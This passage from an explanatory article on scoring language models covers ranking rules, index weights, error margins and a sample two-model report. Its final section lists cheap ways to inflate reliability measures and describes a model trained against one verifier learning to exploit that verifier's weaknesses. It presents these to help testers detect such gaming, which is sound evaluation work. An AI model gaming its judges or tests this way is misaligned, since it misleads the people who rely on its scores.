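To average the four scores, the tester first has to subtract ECE from 100% so that higher is better, which gives A 85% and B 96%. With equal weights, A averages 73% and B 81%. If the other three measures share the remaining weight equally, A scores higher than B only when accuracy has more than 76% of the weight. No weighting is right for everyone, because someone who only needs answers cares about different things from someone who has to defend the reasoning. A profile avoids having to choose weights but gives readers more work, and some will rank the models by the accuracy row alone.

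### How weaker models can reverse a ranking

Averaging is also awkward when scenarios use different metrics, such as the share of right answers in mathematics and the overlap with a reference text in translation. For HELM Lite, Liang and colleagues therefore ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each scenario, averaged over all scenarios. This avoids combining different units, but a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are included, as the HELM team acknowledged.

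Suppose the accuracy figures for A and B come from three scenarios, and the tester later adds two weaker models:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 90% | 70% | 84% |
| B | 84% | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 78% | 73% | 77% |
| D | 78% | 76% | 72% | 75% |

With only A and B in the comparison, A wins two of the three scenarios, so its mean win rate is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. When C and D are added, A beats all three other models in mathematics and science but none in law, so its mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. B beats two of the other three in mathematics and science and all three in law, so its mean win rate is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 7/9. B now leads, although both models' answers are the same as before, because C and D finish between B and A in law and B's 4-point lead there now puts it three places above A.

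This has happened on the HELM leaderboard. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that its top two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the ranking included the weaker Cohere Medium. They expect such reversals to be common, because companies often release a model in several sizes and the largest outperforms the smaller ones at nearly everything. A company could push its model to the top by submitting many slightly worse copies of it.

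Mean win rate does better against another kind of manipulation. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many parts of a test a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed that the model would then get a perfect score on those parts and the same score as before on the rest. These are the results for the median model:

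| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The calculation holds the other models fixed, so it doesn't cover the trick of submitting copies, which works without leaked questions. Pairwise majority ranks one model above another if the first does at least as well on at least half of the tasks. The order of A and B doesn't depend on which other models take part, so the method is resistant to copies. However, it can produce a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

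According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM Capabilities switched from mean win rate to a plain average in 2025, because mean win rate depended on the set of models and reacted strongly to small differences in scores. Stanford CRFM also reports mean scores on its Arabic leaderboard. When every scenario is scored as a share of right answers, a plain average seems the better choice, because a model's result changes only when its own scores do.

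### The weights in a current index

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine tests. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, gives each of four categories a quarter of the total:

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
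| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Nearly all of the index measures success at tasks. The closest it comes to measuring calibration is a 5% share, within AA-Omniscience, for a low hallucination rate. It has no separate component for consistency, robustness to rewording or step validity.

A test's effect on the ranking depends on both its official weight and how far apart the models score on it. A 4-point lead on HLE-Diamond adds 0.4 points to the index, while a 40-point lead on a test with half that weight would add 2. The effect also depends on how scores are scaled. AA-Briefcase gives each model an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that, even with the official weight still at 15%.

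The firm released nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. It added GDP.pdf, a test on long documents, at 10% of the index in September and cut it to 5% in October. Reports should therefore give the version number with any index score, and readers should compare scores only within the same version.

Some tests contain minimum requirements. On AutomationBench-AA, which covers office work across several apps, an agent gets zero for a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. On FrontierCode, a code change gets zero if it fails any check a maintainer would require it to pass. These rules prevent good work on one part of a task from making up for a serious failure on another part, but good scores on other tasks can still offset the zero. For example, an agent that breaks something in 5% of its AutomationBench-AA tasks loses at most 0.25 points on the whole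 index.

### Failures that should not average out

Rabanser and colleagues compute overall reliability as a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint, because otherwise an agent that behaved well in 99% of tasks and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% would lose almost no points.

Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem:

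safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent with severe violations in 1%. A tester should therefore publish the number of violations at each level of severity, as the team did for its airline tasks.

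The overall score also gives individual measures unequal weights, even though it weights their categories equally. The Brier score makes up a third of the total because it is the only measure of predictability, while outcome consistency makes up only a ninth. Robustness to tool faults and new data formats makes up two-ninths, although almost every agent passed those tests. The team sensibly advises users to look at the individual measures that matter to them.

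A hard constraint is a minimum threshold. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require a minimum level of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use, much as aircraft systems need certification. The minimum should rise with the agent's independence. An agent that fails unpredictably at 10% of its tasks may be suitable only for work that someone reviews.

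A company that required a pass^4 of at least 70% would reject Model A, however accurate it was. But a threshold can't rank the models that pass it, and a model close to it can pass or fail by chance. If a model's true pass^4 is exactly 70%, it will pass about half the time. A cautious company would require the whole margin of error to be above the threshold. Thresholds work best for the few things a user can't do without. The user can then compare the remaining models using the profile.

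### How precise each score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. A score of 80% on 200 items has a standard error of 2.8 points, so its margin is about ±5.5 points. With 1,000 items the margin would be ±2.5. Halving a margin takes four times as many items.

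Suppose the tester writes five versions of each of the 200 items. There are now 1,000 prompts, but they are not 1,000 independent questions, because a model that can solve one version can usually solve the others. The versions of an item form a cluster. If there are *m* versions of each item, and the correlation between their scores is *r*, the variance (the square of the standard error) is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

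1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3 and the margin is ±4.3 points instead of ±2.5. If the model always gets all five versions of an item right or all five wrong, the margin is ±5.5, the same as for 200 items.

MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so it is a good model for a test with many versions of each item. Miller reports a correct standard error of 1.62 points on MGSM, compared with 0.86 from the simple formula, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Miller also reports that on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

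The easiest remedy is to average all of a model's results on an item and treat that average as one observation. For more complicated measures, such as ECE, a tester can draw whole items at random many times, recalculate the measure each time and see how much it varies. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that does this for average scores.

Repeated runs of a question belong to the same cluster. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four runs per question halve the variance of the accuracy estimate, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Asking four times as many questions once each would cut it by three-quarters with the same number of responses. Repeated runs are necessary for measuring consistency, but adding new questions is a better way to make the accuracy estimate more precise.

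Small tests can be noisy even when each problem is run several times. The Intelligence Index's version of CritPt has 40 physics problems, each run five times. If a model's chances of solving them were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a score near 50% would have a margin of about ±11 points. That alone would shift the index by about ±1 point.

When two models answer the same questions, the tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of the differences. This usually gives a smaller margin of error than treating the scores as independent, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

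Long rankings need a further correction for the number of comparisons, because some gaps will look significant by chance. Chandrahas examined published MMLU scores for nine older models, which make 36 pairs. After Chandrahas corrected for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, even though MMLU has 14,042 questions. Each of the three would have been significant at the usual 5% level without the correction. Only overall scores were available, so Chandrahas could not compare the models question by question, which might have confirmed some of those gaps.

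### A sample report

Here is a fuller report on the two invented models. Each of 1,000 items has five versions: the original, three rewordings, and one with new numbers and a new answer. Each model answers every version four times. For 300 randomly chosen items, experts check the reasoning in one response from each model. They skip responses with wrong answers because those can't count as process-verified.

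| Measure | Model A | Model B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% ± 1.5 | 80% ± 2.3 | Original wording |
| pass^4 | 60% ± 3.0 | 74% ± 2.7 | Original wording |
| pass@4 | 98% ± 0.9 | 86% ± 2.2 | Original wording |
| Accuracy when reworded | 81% ± 1.4 | 79% ± 2.3 | Three rewordings |
| Accuracy with new numbers | 72% ± 1.9 | 77% ± 2.4 | One version |
| ECE | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | Stated confidence, ten equal-count bins |
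| AUROC | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | Stated confidence |
| Answers with confidence of 90% or more | 95% of answers, of which 85% right | 70% of answers, of which 95% right | Stated confidence |
| Process-verified accuracy | 62% ± 5.5 | 75% ± 4.9 | Experts, 300 items |
| Agreement between two model judges | 86% (kappa 0.62) | 91% (kappa 0.49) | Right answers among the 300 |
| Sound solutions that the first judge accepted | 171 of 186 | 212 of 225 | Expert labels |
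| Faulty solutions that the first judge rejected | 46 of 66 | 11 of 15 | Expert labels |
| Faithfulness | **Not measured** | **Not measured** | No hint test |
| Test items in training data | **Unknown**: developer has not disclosed | None found, according to developer | Developer's statement |

A's accuracy has a narrower margin of error than B's, although both models answered the same items. B nearly always gets the same result on an item in all four runs, so repeating the item adds little information about B's accuracy.

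A's 4-point lead is probably real. If the two models' item scores correlate at 0.4, the lead has a margin of error of about ±2.2 points when the models are compared item by item.

The process scores come from the experts. The judge rows help readers decide whether cheaper model judges could replace the experts next time. If the first judge had marked the 300 items alone, it would have put A at 64% and B at 72%, shrinking B's lead from 13 points to 8. B had only 15 faulty solutions, so the judge's true rate of catching them could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 89%.

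The judges agree on more of B's solutions than A's, but kappa is lower for B because so few of its solutions are faulty.

The last two rows show what the tester doesn't know. Without them, many readers would assume there was nothing to worry about.

### Choosing between the two models

A programmer with good test cases can easily check answers, so they can run a model up to four times and keep the first program that passes. This solves 98% of problems with A and 86% with B. A's inconsistency then helps, and its overconfidence does no harm because the programmer relies on the tests.

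An accountant who asks for tax calculations may have no quick way to check them. Suppose the accountant accepts every answer with a stated confidence of at least 90% and sends the rest to a colleague. Out of 1,000 answers from A, the accountant accepts 950, and about 142 of those are wrong. With B, the accountant accepts 700, and 35 are wrong.

B also creates more work, since the colleague has to check 300 answers instead of 50. But if the colleague also checked 300 of A's answers, choosing the extra 250 at random, about 105 wrong answers would get through, three times as many as with B. B's smaller drop when the numbers change also favours it, because an accountant's clients all have different numbers.

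A would still be the better choice for someone who uses each answer once, checks nothing and loses little when an answer is wrong.

### What the full profile costs

Running five versions of each of 1,000 items four times takes 20,000 responses per model, compared with 1,000 for a simple accuracy test. At 10 cents per response, that is $2,000 per model instead of $100. A company that spends millions on training can afford this, but a university group that wants to test thirty models may not be able to.

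Expert time is a bigger problem. If an expert needs 20 minutes to check a reasoning trace, checking all 20,000 would take more than 6,600 hours, or over three years of full-time work. Checking 300 takes at most 100 hours. Experts therefore need to check a sample of traces, which gives process-verified accuracy a wider margin of error.

A tester can also run the original wording four times and each altered version once, which takes 8,000 responses instead of 20,000. The tester then can't calculate pass^4 for the altered versions, but few readers will need it.

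If the tester wants only the average effect of rewording, each item can have one randomly chosen rewording instead of all three. Perlitz and colleagues did something similar when they spread HELM's three sets of solved examples across different questions, and they got more reliable results from the same number of responses. One rewording per item isn't enough for measures that compare versions of the same item, such as the worst result for each question.

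Perlitz and colleagues also found that using only a tenth of HELM's questions per scenario barely changed the ranking, whereas dropping whole scenarios made the ranking much less reliable. They designed a procedure that starts with 20 questions per scenario and adds more only while the model might still rank highly. This cut computation by a factor of up to 200.

A ranking can be stable even when the individual scores are imprecise. With 100 items, A's pass^4 of 60% would have a margin of nearly ±10 points. Even with all of its questions, HELM could not reliably determine which model was best. Small samples are useful for ruling out weak models, and the full profile is worth running when the choice is between a few strong ones.

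### When developers aim at the new measures

Goodhart's law applies to these measures as much as to accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise reliability scores without fixing the failures behind them, which would create a false sense of security. Each of the main measures has a cheap way to improve it:

| Measure | A cheap way to improve it | Where the trick would show |
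|---|---|---|
| ECE | State the model's average accuracy as its confidence every time | AUROC falls to 0.5 |
| Outcome consistency | Fail at the same tasks every time | Accuracy and pass^4 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | Do worse on the original wording | Accuracy |
| Process-verified accuracy | Write traces that the judge likes | Expert marks on a sample |
| Verifier agreement | Use two nearly identical judges | Judge accuracy on labelled items |

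A profile is harder to game than any one of its scores, because a trick that raises one score often lowers another or leaves it unchanged. The last two tricks would not show up without expert labels, so those labels are among the most valuable parts of the report.

A long profile also gives companies more scores to choose from when they advertise. If a tester compares two equally good models on ten independent measures, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is about 40%. A tester can reduce this risk by naming the main comparisons before running the test and correcting for the number of comparisons.

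Testing each model on new questions prevents its developer from raising the score by tuning to questions it has already seen. An earlier version of Scale AI's leaderboards, for example, listed a model only the first time its developer encountered the prompts. The developer's next model then needs new questions, so a higher score might only mean that those questions are easier. A tester can make scores on the two sets comparable by including some of the same secret questions in both, but this works only while those questions stay secret.

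Generating test items automatically takes less work than writing each one by hand. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that can rename data fields, reorder responses and vary the rate of tool faults, partly so that agents can't look up the answers online. But a developer who knows a test's template can generate millions of practice items from it, so testers also need new *kinds* of question from time to time, which people or other models have to write and check.

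Even with fresh items, a company can test many variants and publish only the best result. How much this inflates a score is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* described the practice on Chatbot Arena, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the claimed gain of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen variance. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but it doesn't refute the claim that picking the best variant inflates the score. Readers can estimate the inflation if the tester publishes the standard error and the number of variants. Retesting the winner on fresh items removes the inflation.

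A model trained to satisfy one verifier may learn that verifier's weaknesses, so the verifier's verdicts are no longer good evidence about that model. Keeping other verifiers out of training helps detect this. Suppose two verifiers each accept 70% of a model's solutions. After the model is trained against the first verifier, the first accepts 90% and the second accepts 75%. The second verifier's acceptance rate rose by only 5 points, compared with 20 for the first, so most of the apparent gain is probably specific to the first verifier.

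This works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Language models from different companies share many errors, so a trick that fools the first judge may also fool the second. The second judge also gradually stops being independent if the developer keeps choosing the versions it scores highest. Proof checkers are much safer to use in both training and testing, provided someone checks the formal statements. For other reasoning, the best final check is a small set of fresh items, marked by experts whose verdicts the developer has never used for training or selection. This check costs too much to repeat for every version, so developers should save it for versions they intend to release.
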